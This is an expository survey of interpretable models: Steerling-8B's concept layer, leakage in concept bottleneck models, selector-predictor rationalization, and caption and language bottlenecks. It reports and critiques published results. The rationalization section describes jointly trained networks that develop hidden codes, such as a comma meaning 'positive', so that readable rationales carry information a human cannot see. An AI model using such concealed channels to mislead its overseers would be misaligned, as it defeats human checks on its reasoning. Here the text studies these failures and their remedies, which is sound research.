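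A model that writes text needs far more concepts than a classifier, because its next word could concern almost anything. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes one such model, Steerling-8B, built by the company Guide Labs. It has 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. All figures for Steerling below are the company's own measurements.

Guide Labs first built a list of 33,732 concepts. It had a language model tag passages of text, grouped the nearly 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and removed incoherent groups and near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled the whole training collection, about 11 billion passages. A language model rated the relevance of these labels at an average of 2.94 out of 5, so many of them fit only loosely.

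The company also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. It showed them only the words most associated with each of 100 sampled concepts. In 55% of responses, people said the words formed a recognisable idea, and in 17% they found the words incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, and names written by other people 3.50. This is good evidence about the names, but it doesn't show that Steerling uses each concept as its name suggests.

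### Known concepts, discovered concepts and the residual

A language model turns its text into a list of numbers, h, and uses h to give every possible next word a score. Steerling differs slightly in that it learns by filling in masked words, and it writes text in blocks. Guide Labs also added the same concept layer to ordinary next-word models, where the arithmetic is identical. The layer splits h into three parts:

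h = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual.

The known part is Σ aᵢKᵢ, where aᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the strength of concept i, and Kᵢ is a list of numbers that the model has learned for that concept. The discovered part has the same form, but its concepts come from training and have no labels. There are about 101,000 of them, three times as many as the known ones. The residual is whatever remains of h. Since the score of a word is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, it splits in the same way:

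score = score from known concepts + score from discovered concepts + score from residual.

This split is exact by definition, because the residual is whatever remains of h after the other two parts are subtracted. LIME's surrogate, by contrast, only approximates the model it describes. When the residual is kept, the layer removes no information on the way to the word scores. The residual is therefore a side channel, and Steerling has exact accounting but isn't a strict bottleneck. The discovered concepts aren't readable either until someone works out what they stand for.

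Guide Labs uses several training methods to make the model's predictions depend more on the concepts. One loss trains the known concepts to match their labels. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its scores for each word as 1 − Π(1 − aᵢ), the chance that the concept occurs at least once. If two words score 0.5 each, the passage scores 0.75. A second loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what the known ones leave out, and a third discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. Training also drops the residual at random, so the model learns to rely on it less.

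On some training steps, Guide Labs replaces the model's known-concept scores with the true labels, as in Koh and colleagues' independent method. It did this at every step at first, then reduced the rate to half of the steps. Rates below half weakened the match between the known concepts and the words they promoted, and did not improve the model's performance.

The company measures how much passes through the residual by comparing the absolute values of each part's contribution to a word's score. In Steerling, the known and discovered concepts together account for 87.6% of the total and the residual for the other 12.4%. The concepts' share rose from 62% to 85% during the main training run.

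This measure can make the residual look less important than it is. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a word's score, the discovered concepts subtract 4, and the residual adds 1. Ignoring signs, the concepts account for nine tenths of the total, but the residual supplies half of the final score of 2. The 87.6% also combines named and unnamed concepts, so a model could reach a high figure while relying mostly on unnamed ones.

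Intervening on a concept is a more direct test. Guide Labs tried to make a late version of Steerling from the main training run write about each of 72 randomly chosen concepts, by adding the numbers learned for that concept to the model's activations. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2. This steering brought out the concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt (1.07 versus 0.91), but the text was much less fluent (0.97 versus 1.59). About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the company steered toward them. Guide Labs attributes this to the lack of such edits in training, and it added a training phase that includes them.

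### What the concept layer costs

The clearest way to measure how much the layer increases a model's error is to train the same model with and without it. Guide Labs did this for ordinary and masked-word models across three orders of magnitude of computation. It concludes that the layer causes a small, fixed shift in the exponents of the curves that relate computation to error, rather than a penalty that grows with size. Because the shift is in the exponents, it doesn't mean that the models lose a fixed amount of accuracy.

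The concept models improved faster as they grew. For ordinary next-word models, error scaled as computation to the power −0.070 with the concept layer and −0.060 without it. Guide Labs attributes this largely to the poor performance of the smallest concept models, in which the layer took up about 89% of all parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling. The experiments therefore give some reason to think that the error added by the layer does not grow with scale, but they don't establish how large it is in a big model. Steerling's error was somewhat higher than the fitted curve had predicted.

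Guide Labs also compared Steerling with other open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Steerling came within about 10% of their average score on standard tests, a respectable result given the difference in computation. The other models also differ in their data and design, so the gap does not isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. Guide Labs did isolate the effect of removing the residual in a trial with a smaller model, and performance fell enough that the company kept the residual.

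## What concept scores carry beyond their names

Engineers can measure or remove Steerling's residual because it is a separate part of the model. But the concept scores can also carry extra information, in differences too small for a reader to notice. This is called leakage, and it can happen even in a model with no side channel.

### How a "yes" can identify a species

Suppose two species of bird both have wing bars. A concept bottleneck model scores "has wing bars" at 0.91 for photographs of species A and 0.93 for photographs of species B. A person reads either score as "yes", which is correct. But the second step can compute

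1000 × (score − 0.92)

and choose species B whenever the result is positive. It gets −10 for A and +10 for B, so it separates the species perfectly using a feature that they share.

Joint training favours such scores because they add little to the concept loss and take much more off the prediction loss. The usual concept loss for a feature that is present is −ln(score), which is 0.094 for a score of 0.91 and 0.073 for a score of 0.93, so the lower score adds about 0.02 for each photograph of species A. If nothing else in the model separated the two species, the second step could only give each a probability of one half, at a loss of 0.69 per photograph. The small gap in the scores removes nearly all of this prediction loss. Joint training also multiplies the concept loss by λ, which Koh and colleagues set to 0.01 for the birds.

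These scores are soft, whereas a model with hard concepts rounds each score to 0 or 1 before the second step receives it. Both species then get a 1, and the difference between their scores is lost. The first step could then pass on extra information only by giving some wrong answers, and comparing its answers with the labels would reveal them.

The example also shows how an accurate correction can make a prediction wrong. An expert looks at a bird of species A, confirms that it has wing bars, and sets the score to 1. The second step now computes +80 and chooses species B.

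### One knee finding did almost as well as ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for this effect in the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. For each of the ten findings, they trained models whose bottleneck held only that finding. For comparison, they also predicted the arthritis grade from the finding's true value. The table gives the error, measured in grades.

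| Model | One finding (lowest to highest error) | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Even when measured correctly, no single finding brought the error below 0.59. Every joint model had a lower error, and the best matched the ordinary network without a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' experiment. Removing nine of the ten findings barely raised the joint models' error, so their single remaining score must have carried a good deal of information about the grade beyond the finding it was named after.

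The sequential models also slightly outperformed the true values on nine of the ten findings, even though their first step was trained without the grades. This is probably because a soft score reflects how advanced the disease looks more finely than a radiologist's whole-number label does. Keeping the grades out of the first step's training therefore greatly reduces leakage but may not remove all of it.

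Another early paper, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), showed that soft scores let the second step use information about other concepts or about the answer, according to Espinosa Zarlenga. Sinha and Zhang add that joint training caused significant leakage even when the researchers had explicitly removed the correlations between concepts.

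Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to see which pixels the concept scores depended on. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with independent training too. Saliency maps are weak evidence, and the researchers say existing methods may not suit these models. But Sinha and Zhang describe a more direct test, in which Raman and colleagues covered the part of the image showing a concept and found that models still gave confident values for it.

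Since the bird labels are the same for every member of a species, a network can recognise the species from the whole bird and infer the colour of its legs. Rounding the scores to yes or no would not prevent this, because the network can still base a "yes" about the legs on the wings.

### Measuring the excess

A concept can legitimately say something about the answer. Bone spurs do go with severe arthritis, so a good score for bone spurs should help to predict the grade. Leakage is whatever the score reveals beyond that. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn this into two measures. Write cᵢ for the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ for the model's score, and H(y) for the total uncertainty about the answer y. The concepts-task leakage of concept i is

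CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y) ).

If the two species in the wing-bar example are equally common, H(y) is one bit. Both species have wing bars, so the true concept carries zero bits about the species, while the soft score carries one. The leakage is therefore 1, the highest possible value, but it is 0 with hard scores.

Interconcept leakage is the corresponding excess between two concepts:

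ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) ).

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage, which describes how far the cancer has spread. The two are correlated, but doctors define and assess them separately. If a model's score for grade also contains information about stage, a doctor may misread the score.

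Averaging over concepts gives one figure for a whole model, and averaging over pairs of concepts gives another. Both figures would miss a signal that is spread over several scores and can't be detected in any single score or pair.

To test whether the measures predict anything useful, Parisini and colleagues trained 60 or 70 models on each of six artificial datasets. They then replaced all of a model's scores with the true values and compared its accuracy with that of a second step trained on true values from the start. The shortfall in accuracy rose with both concepts-task leakage (correlations of 0.54 to 0.84) and interconcept leakage (0.48 to 0.86). They call the result for concepts-task leakage significant on all six datasets, though on one of them the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

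One pair of models shows why ordinary accuracy figures are not enough. Both classified computer-drawn objects and got every concept and every final answer right. They differed only in λ, which was 0.1 in one and 0.01 in the other. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, the model with λ = 0.1 still got every answer right, but the other model's accuracy fell to about 33%. Its scores had already rounded to the true values, so the whole drop came from losing the information in the exact scores.

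Poor results after corrections are therefore good evidence of leakage. Parisini and colleagues warn that leakage can still be present when results are good, and Debot and Marra found the same for side channels.

The researchers also varied the training conditions to see what causes leakage. Leakage increased when λ was small and when the concept scores were unbounded instead of probabilities. Raising λ reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero, and very high values often made training fail. Leakage also increased in eight of nine comparisons when they removed about a third of the concepts, and in seven of nine when they made the answer depend on the concepts in a way that a weighted sum could not express.

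### What it costs to remove leakage

Hard concepts with independent training remove leakage as Parisini and colleagues define it. The table compares the accuracy of these models and jointly trained soft models on two of the researchers' artificial image sets. The soft models had a fairly high λ.

| Images | Condition | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Concepts and second step adequate | 93.5% | 94.4% |
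| Flat shapes | Concepts missing | 68.2% | 70.1% |
| Flat shapes | Second step too simple | 98.3% | 92.8% |
| Solid objects | Concepts and second step adequate | 100% | 100% |
| Solid objects | Concepts missing | 67.5% | 65.3% |
| Solid objects | Second step too simple | 99.8% | 85.4% |

Hard concepts greatly reduced accuracy only when the second step was too simple for the task. In those cases, the soft models stayed accurate by moving part of the rule into the scores. This is awkward for people who choose a weighted sum because they can read it, since the part of the rule that the sum leaves out may be in the scores, where they can't see it.

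On real photographs, independent training can reduce accuracy, as it did on Koh and colleagues' bird photographs, and the loss is larger when the concept list is short.

Sinha and Zhang list other remedies, such as separating an image into independent factors before matching them to concepts, or treating each concept as a probability distribution. Several of the remedies they list add unlabelled concepts or a side channel to carry information that might otherwise end up in the named scores.

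Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep joint training but penalise leakage directly. Their model reads an image together with a text. Its training loss includes the term

[ ( I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ) / H(y) ]²

for the concepts, so the model loses whenever a score reveals more or less about the answer than the true concept does. Calculating mutual information by sorting scores into bins would not work here, because training has to know how a tiny change in a score affects the loss. The researchers use smooth estimates of the scores' distribution instead.

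They also replace the weighted sum in the second step with a Kolmogorov–Arnold layer. In a weighted sum, doubling a concept's score doubles its contribution to a class. In the new layer, the contribution can follow any curve built from short straight pieces, and the model adds up the contributions. A person can still plot each curve. For the class "Sports", for example, the contribution of "athletic performance" rises with the score and then levels off.

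The clearest example comes from news articles in four sections, covering sports, food, music and technology. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" was highest for sports articles, as expected, but it also differed clearly among the other three sections, a difference that athletics does not explain. Later in training, the scores for those three sections became nearly the same.

On the news data, adding the penalty reduced concepts-task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.2% to 98.0%. Interconcept leakage also fell, though the penalty does not target it, and of the four models, only the researchers' improved consistently as they corrected its concepts. These two results are stronger evidence than the drop in concepts-task leakage, which the researchers trained the model to reduce.

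The bottleneck reduced accuracy more on photographs of 15 bird species. The model got 79.3% right, compared with 66.2% for an independent model and 91.3% for a network with no bottleneck. This 12-point loss occurred even though the input already stated many of the concepts, because Moreau and colleagues had written the accompanying descriptions from each bird's labelled attributes. The paper claims that its model had the lowest leakage on every dataset. With a larger underlying network, though, the independent bird model leaked less (0.025 versus 0.045) but was also less accurate (72.3% versus 85.3%).

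The "true concept" values in these experiments came from the similarity scores of other neural networks, and those scores may themselves carry information beyond their names. A penalty that compares a model's scores with these values cannot detect any extra information that both contain.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's paper argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If the input x contains information about the answer y that the concepts c lack, the conditional mutual information I(y; x | c) is above zero. A model that passes on only the concepts cannot use that information, so a leak-free model will often be too inaccurate for anyone to want.

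The paper therefore defines benign leakage. Each concept's representation must split into a part for the concept itself and a remainder, R, and two conditions must hold:

- Sufficiency: I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c), meaning that the remainders together supply what the concept list lacks.
- Localisation: changing the concept's own part changes the prediction by as much as the true concept warrants, given the other concepts.

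To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It replaces all the concepts with their true values, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and penalises errors in the answer:

Σ L_Y( f(g(x) with every concept set to c), y ).

The second step then learns to work with correct concepts, and the remainder only has to provide what they leave out. Minimising this term provably favours sufficiency if corrections already leave the remainder intact, but there is no such guarantee for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from where it always appears is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

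The main experiment used bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independent model got 47.6% of the species right. A model with 500 extra unlabelled neurons and the new training term got 73.3% and predicted the 22 concepts about as well. Its accuracy also rose as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected its concepts. Without the new term, some leaky models had stopped responding to corrections.

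Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the weights in the second step by listing, for each species, the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the leaky model and the independent one had 4.3 of the five in common, although the leaky model had 522 inputs. Two independent models trained from different random starting points had 4.5 in common. A leaky model trained without the new term had only 2.0 in common with the independent one.

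These results show that corrections can be useful despite leakage. They are consistent with the findings of Parisini and colleagues, because in their models a correction overwrote the same number that carried the leaked information, whereas the 500 extra neurons keep their values when someone corrects a concept. On an animal dataset with very few concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found that models without a separate place for the remaining information still lost accuracy as concepts were corrected, even with the new training term.

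The two papers disagree most sharply about concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2022. These models represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the concept's score. A correction selects one of the lists. But the network computes both lists from the image, so either can contain almost anything about it. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that these models respond well to corrections. Parisini and colleagues found that the lists clustered by the final answer at every setting they tried. When they increased the weight on the concept labels, the leaked information moved from the scores to the lists. In their view, how well corrections work does not measure how interpretable these models are.

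Espinosa Zarlenga argues more broadly that critics can't test their claim that leakage destroys interpretability, because they have no agreed measure of it. The paper shows that a leaky model can match a leak-free one on concept accuracy, corrections and the five largest weights. But the models that classified computer-drawn objects also had equal concept accuracy while differing greatly in leakage, so a tie on that measure is weak evidence that two models are equally interpretable. The five largest weights leave out hundreds of smaller ones, whose combined contribution could be larger. Debot and Marra's side-channel test would be more direct.

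In the bird experiment, the leaky model identified the species correctly in 25.7 more photographs per hundred than the independent model, which was restricted to 22 concepts. So the leaky model was right where the independent one was wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. Someone reading those concepts would often be unable to work out why the leaky model got these right.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse a bird's actual species, which the 22 concepts can't fully explain, with the prediction of a hard, leak-free model, which they fully determine even when it is wrong. Such a model's explanations are faithful, but its answers are often wrong. Whether it is better than an accurate model with partial explanations depends on the use. A birdwatcher would probably choose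 the accurate model, while a court that must give a defendant the reasons for a decision has a stronger case for the one with faithful explanations.

Parisini and colleagues suggest a check before engineers have to make this choice. Engineers can train several classifiers, from simple to complex, on the true concept values. If even the most complex one does poorly, the list of concepts is probably incomplete. Parisini and colleagues then advise finding more concepts or concluding that the dataset does not suit a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga would instead add separate neurons to carry the remaining information in a controlled way. If engineers accept some leakage, it is better to keep it in separate neurons than in the named scores, because engineers can measure a separate part and switch it off.

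### When a missing concept distorts the others

Both positions so far treat a missing concept only as a gap in the model's set of concepts. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the missing concept also disturbs the concepts the model has.

In one thought experiment, a person who believes the Earth is flat navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But a traveller who goes down towards the Earth's centre gets closer to both. To someone without a concept of depth, the two distances seem to behave inconsistently.

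In general, take two known concepts, r and l, and an unnamed feature, j, that a network has learned. Let s(a, b) be a similarity that is positive when a and b go together and negative when they oppose each other. The three are frustrated if

sign s(r, l) ≠ sign[ s(r, j) · s(l, j) ].

The two distances are negatively related to each other, so the left side is negative. Each is also negatively related to depth, so the product of those two terms is positive. Because the signs differ, depth frustrates the pair.

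The researchers get the unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder. They calculate similarity by comparing directions in the network's activations, giving more weight to directions that change an ordinary classifier's predictions when it is unsure. In simulations of a flat and a round Earth, they found more frustration on the round one with the weighted measure, but no significant difference when they compared directions without the weighting.

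They also derive how a missing concept affects the best accuracy that the known concepts allow, in a simplified case where all relationships are linear and all quantities follow bell curves:

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) · arctan √[ (A + 2B + C) / D ].

Here A is the strength of the known concepts' effect on the answer. C is the part of the missing concept's effect that someone could infer from the known ones, and D is the rest of that effect, plus noise. B is positive if the inferred part pushes the answer in the same direction as the known concepts, and negative if it pushes the other way. Frustration acts mainly through B.

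Suppose A and D are both 1. If the missing concept is unrelated to the known ones, B and C are 0 and the accuracy is 75%. If C is 0.25 and B is 0.5, the accuracy rises to about 81%. If C is 0.25 and B is −0.5, the accuracy falls to about 65%. The missing concept is equally related to the known ones in the last two cases, but it works against them when B is negative, which is the frustrated case.

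Experiments on 600 artificial datasets were consistent with this. Concept bottleneck models were less accurate under frustration, while an ordinary network did about as well whether the missing concept opposed the known ones or reinforced them. The bottleneck models also predicted the known concepts less accurately, and the correlations between their scores differed from the true ones.

This last result complicates the defence of leakage. If a missing concept can distort the scores of the remaining concepts, supplying the missing information through extra neurons might restore accuracy but leave those scores misleading. The experiments don't show whether this would happen, because the bottleneck models had no extra neurons. If they had, they might have used them for the missing information and learned the known concepts properly.

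Another option is to add the missing concept to the list. The researchers tried this on two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 headlines and telling gulls from terns. In the headlines, positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but both go with strong sentiment. For each task, the researchers trained one model on two concepts and another on all three. The frustration between the original two concepts was lower in the model with the third.

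The evidence is thin, with a p-value of 0.0488 in both tasks from ten overlapping splits of the data. The researchers also picked the third concept themselves, knowing it would conflict with the other two. In practice, the method would only point an engineer to an unnamed feature of a sparse autoencoder.

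## Classifiers that see only a passage of text

Some systems give the classifier a passage of text instead of scores for a fixed list of concepts. Text can include things that such a list usually leaves out. Each word is either present or absent, so text also has no decimal places that could carry information nobody can read, as graded scores can. But there are far more possible passages than combinations of yes-or-no answers, and the choice of words can also carry information.

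### Predicting a rating from a few selected words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on beer reviews. One, the selector, reads the whole review and chooses which words to keep. The other, the predictor, receives only those words, called the rationale, and predicts how many stars the reviewer gave for a quality such as the beer's look. In one five-star example, the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

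Nobody tells the selector which words are right. Training minimises the average of

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ · Σ zₜ + λ₂ · Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where zₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it drops it. The first penalty counts the kept words. The second counts the places where a kept stretch begins or ends, so it discourages fragments. Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ₂ to twice that. With λ₁ at 0.0003, a ten-word phrase in the middle of a review costs 10 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0042, while ten scattered words cost 0.015. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and a network that read the full reviews had an average squared error of about 0.009. Scattering the words therefore adds more to the cost than that network's average error.

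To test the rationales, the researchers used 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the aspect it described. The table shows the percentage of selected words that came from a sentence about the right aspect. The selector kept 14% of the words for the look aspect and 7% for the other two.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on single words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
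| Network that weights words by importance | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector and predictor | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

These figures are high, but people had marked sentences rather than individual words, so even a comma counts as correct if it comes from the right sentence. The test therefore shows that the selector found the right part of the review, but not that the selected words explain the rating.

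### How a comma can mean "positive"

The predictor receives only the words that the selector keeps. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes this as a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. But the selector processes the whole review, so the dropped words can still affect the prediction by influencing which words it keeps.

Consider a simpler task with two classes, positive and negative, and these two reviews:

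- "Dark, clear, with a thick head. Lovely." (positive)
- "Pale, thin, no head. Looks like dishwater." (negative)

Suppose two beer reviews, one positive and one negative, both contain commas and full stops. The selector classifies the first as positive and keeps only a comma, then classifies the second as negative and keeps only a full stop. If the predictor has learned that a comma means "positive" and a full stop means "negative", it gets both right. A person reading either rationale sees only a punctuation mark and learns nothing about the beer.

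Joint training can reach this code in small steps. Suppose half the reviews are positive, and that early in training the selector happens to keep a comma in 55% of the positive reviews and 45% of the negative ones. The predictor then learns to treat a comma as weak evidence of a positive review. The selector can now reduce the loss by keeping commas in positive reviews a little more often, which makes the comma better evidence, and the cycle repeats. The length penalty also favors this code, because a comma is shorter than "a thick head". A narrow bottleneck doesn't prevent it either, since a two-class answer needs only one bit, which a choice between two punctuation marks supplies.

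Steganography means encoding information in readable text in a way that the text's ordinary meaning doesn't reveal. Here, training that rewards two networks for getting the answer right together can produce it, even without any intention to hide anything.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) named this failure degeneration and demonstrated it with a selector that first predicted the label from the full review, then used that prediction to choose words. On reviews of a beer's appearance, the predictor got 87.0% right from about eight words, while a classifier that read the full review got 87.1%. The researchers then trained a separate classifier on the words the selector had dropped, and it got 85.8% right. When words were dropped at random instead, the figure was 83.1%. The selector had therefore passed on the answer while leaving most of the evidence for it in the discarded text.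 For one review that called a beer cloudy and "pretty gross", the selector kept a full stop and the words "looks", "no" and "no".

The paper's remedy is a third network that tries to predict the label from the dropped words. If L_P is the predictor's loss and L_D is the loss of this third network, the selector pays a penalty of

max( 0, L_P − L_D + h )

so it avoids the penalty only if the dropped words predict the label worse than the kept ones by a margin h. This reduced accuracy on the dropped words from 85.8% to 73.6%, and accuracy on the kept words only from 87.0% to 85.3%. For the cloudy beer, the rationale became "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". The penalty forces telling words into the rationale, but it doesn't force the predictor to use them, and a code could still survive among them.

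The same thing happens with images. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) examined a jointly trained system that kept a single pixel of each handwritten digit. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits because the pixel's location indicated which digit the selector had recognised. The paper also proves that the training objective favours this behaviour. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises every extra feature, the best solution never keeps more than one feature.

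Jethani and colleagues prevent the code by training the predictor on random selections, in which a coin flip decides whether to keep each feature. Because these selections never depend on the input, the predictor learns how the features themselves relate to the answer. They warn that training a new predictor on the selector's choices is not enough to expose a code, since the new predictor can learn it too.

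### Training the selector and predictor separately

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, took the two networks apart for a more practical reason. Joint training was unstable, because keeping a word is an all-or-nothing choice and the selector has to learn by trying out selections. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts, and use a post-hoc method to score how important each word was to it.
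2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous stretch, up to a fixed length.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever sees the kept words.

The importance scores may be unfaithful to the first classifier, but that doesn't matter here because that classifier doesn't make the final prediction. The table compares the best version of each method by F1, a measure of accuracy that here gives every class equal weight. A perfect F1 score is 1.

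| Task | Words kept | Full text | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Findings of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Separate training also gave steadier results. On the single sentences, scores from five runs of joint training with different random starting points ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, compared with 0.80 to 0.82 for FRESH. Reading less text barely lowers the score on film reviews, which are long and repetitive, but on single sentences it nearly doubles the shortfall from a perfect score. The results also depend on how words are scored. With one scoring method, *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*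 (2023) found that FRESH did slightly better than a classifier given the full text on Yelp reviews (97.1 versus 96.9).

Training the selector and the final classifier separately removes the incentive for a code, because the selector gets no feedback on whether the final classifier succeeded. A code could still arise, because the importance scores come from a classifier that has already computed an answer. The pattern of kept words may depend on that answer, and the final classifier can learn the pattern.

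Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested for this. They trained a network to predict each system's decision from only the positions of the kept words, not the words themselves. On film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, the network was right 69.1% of the time for Lei and colleagues' jointly trained system and 54.2% for the separately trained FRESH. On news topics, where guessing gives 25%, the figures were 41.4% and 35.4%. On clinical trials the order was reversed, with 33.5% for Lei and colleagues' system, which is about chance, and 38.9% for FRESH. Separate training therefore usually weakens the signal without removing it. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a usable signal doesn't prove that the predictor uses it. Some of the signal may also be harmless, because the list of positions reveals how long the text is.

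They also describe a problem that no test of positions would catch. An invented film review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose a selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and has also learned from human examples that people highlight words like "disappointed". It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", but passes on "disappointed". The predictor then predicts "negative" from that word, and the rationale looks sensible. Yet if the film were about Hawaii, the system would have predicted "positive". The selected word faithfully explains the predictor's output, but the selector may have already determined the result.

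Jacovi and Goldberg propose giving up the bottleneck. A model would predict from the full text, select words afterwards, and check that it gives the same answer when it sees only those words. People would read the selection as evidence for the decision, not as its complete basis. This avoids codes and lost accuracy, but it makes the rationale a post-hoc explanation.

Other researchers have kept joint training and tried to make codes less likely. In *FR* (2022), the selector and predictor share the part of the network that interprets words, which makes it harder for them to develop different interpretations. The problem has persisted despite several such fixes, and *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) addresses it in selectors and predictors built from modern language models.

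### Classifying a photograph from its caption

Selecting words only works when the input is text. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to photographs by having a model write the text. They use Qwen3-VL, which takes in images and produces text, without adjusting its parameters. They use a fixed prompt to make it describe features such as colour, shape and markings without naming the object. It writes five captions per photograph, or three for the largest dataset, with varying amounts of randomness.

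A program then replaces the name of any class or wider group with a phrase like "the object". Otherwise the captioner could write "sparrow" and the classifier would only have to repeat it. Finally, the researchers train a text classifier, which never sees the image, on the censored captions and average its scores over each photograph's captions.

The table gives the percentage of photographs that the system classified correctly. For comparison, it shows the best result that Cagliyan and colleagues list for a concept bottleneck model that processes the image itself.

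| Photographs | Captions only | Best concept model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 96.4 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 81.1 | 92.5 |
| Birds (200 species) | 76.9 | 86.7 |
| Food (101 dishes) | 93.7 | 92.6 |
| Flowers (102 kinds) | 84.2 | 99.2 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 73.9 | 83.7 |

The captions did best on food and fell 15 points behind on flowers, perhaps because the differences between similar flowers are hard to put into words. The systems use different underlying networks, so the gaps don't measure the effect of the text bottleneck alone. The paper also includes no ordinary image classifier. An ordinary network that Koh and colleagues trained on the same bird dataset in 2020 got 82.5% right, which suggests that the captions lose useful information about birds even by an older standard.

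How well a classifier can identify images from captions alone depends on the captions and on how it processes them. *TextTeacher* (2026) fitted a simple linear classifier to numerical summaries of captions from another model, and the classifier got only about 53% of images right. Cagliyan and colleagues asked for distinguishing details in the captions and trained all but the lowest layers of their text classifier. The two results can't be compared directly because the set-ups differ.

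Freezing the captioner rules out a private code like the comma one, because training the classifier can't change how the captioner writes. The captions also contain none of the graded scores that let concept models leak information. Explanation bottleneck models lack both protections, since they train the text-writing part for the task and let the classifier read the image as well. One did better than the classifier that reads only captions on birds (81.0%) and worse on ImageNet (67.8%).

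Cagliyan and colleagues overstate their case when they call their design leakage-free by construction. The captioner may recognise a cardinal and mention a black face even when a leaf hides the face, much as a concept model may infer leg colour from the species. The program would delete the word "cardinal" but leave the description, and a reader would assume the face was visible in the photograph. The classifier can also learn from patterns of phrasing that a person wouldn't notice.

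The paper's tests don't show whether the phrases in a caption are true of the photograph. The researchers measured each phrase's importance by deleting it from the caption and recording how far the score of the correct class fell. They then had GPT-3.5 judge whether the most important phrases suited their classes. It approved 92% of them for birds, but a phrase that suits a species can still be false of a particular photograph.

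The researchers also added the top phrase of the correct class to captions from the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong. Accuracy on those classes rose from 41.7% to 55.5% for birds and from 60.6% to 72.8% for flowers. This confirms that the text drives the prediction. It is weaker evidence of how useful corrections would be, because the researchers knew the right answer when they chose each phrase, and they chose it because it raised that answer's score in the same classifier.

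### Predicting a student's answers from a written summary

*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a text bottleneck to describe what a student knows. One language model, the encoder, reads the student's past answers and writes a short summary. Another, the decoder, receives the summary and a new question, and predicts whether the student will answer it correctly. The decoder has no access to the past answers, whereas a language model that writes out its reasoning can normally still read the original input when it answers.

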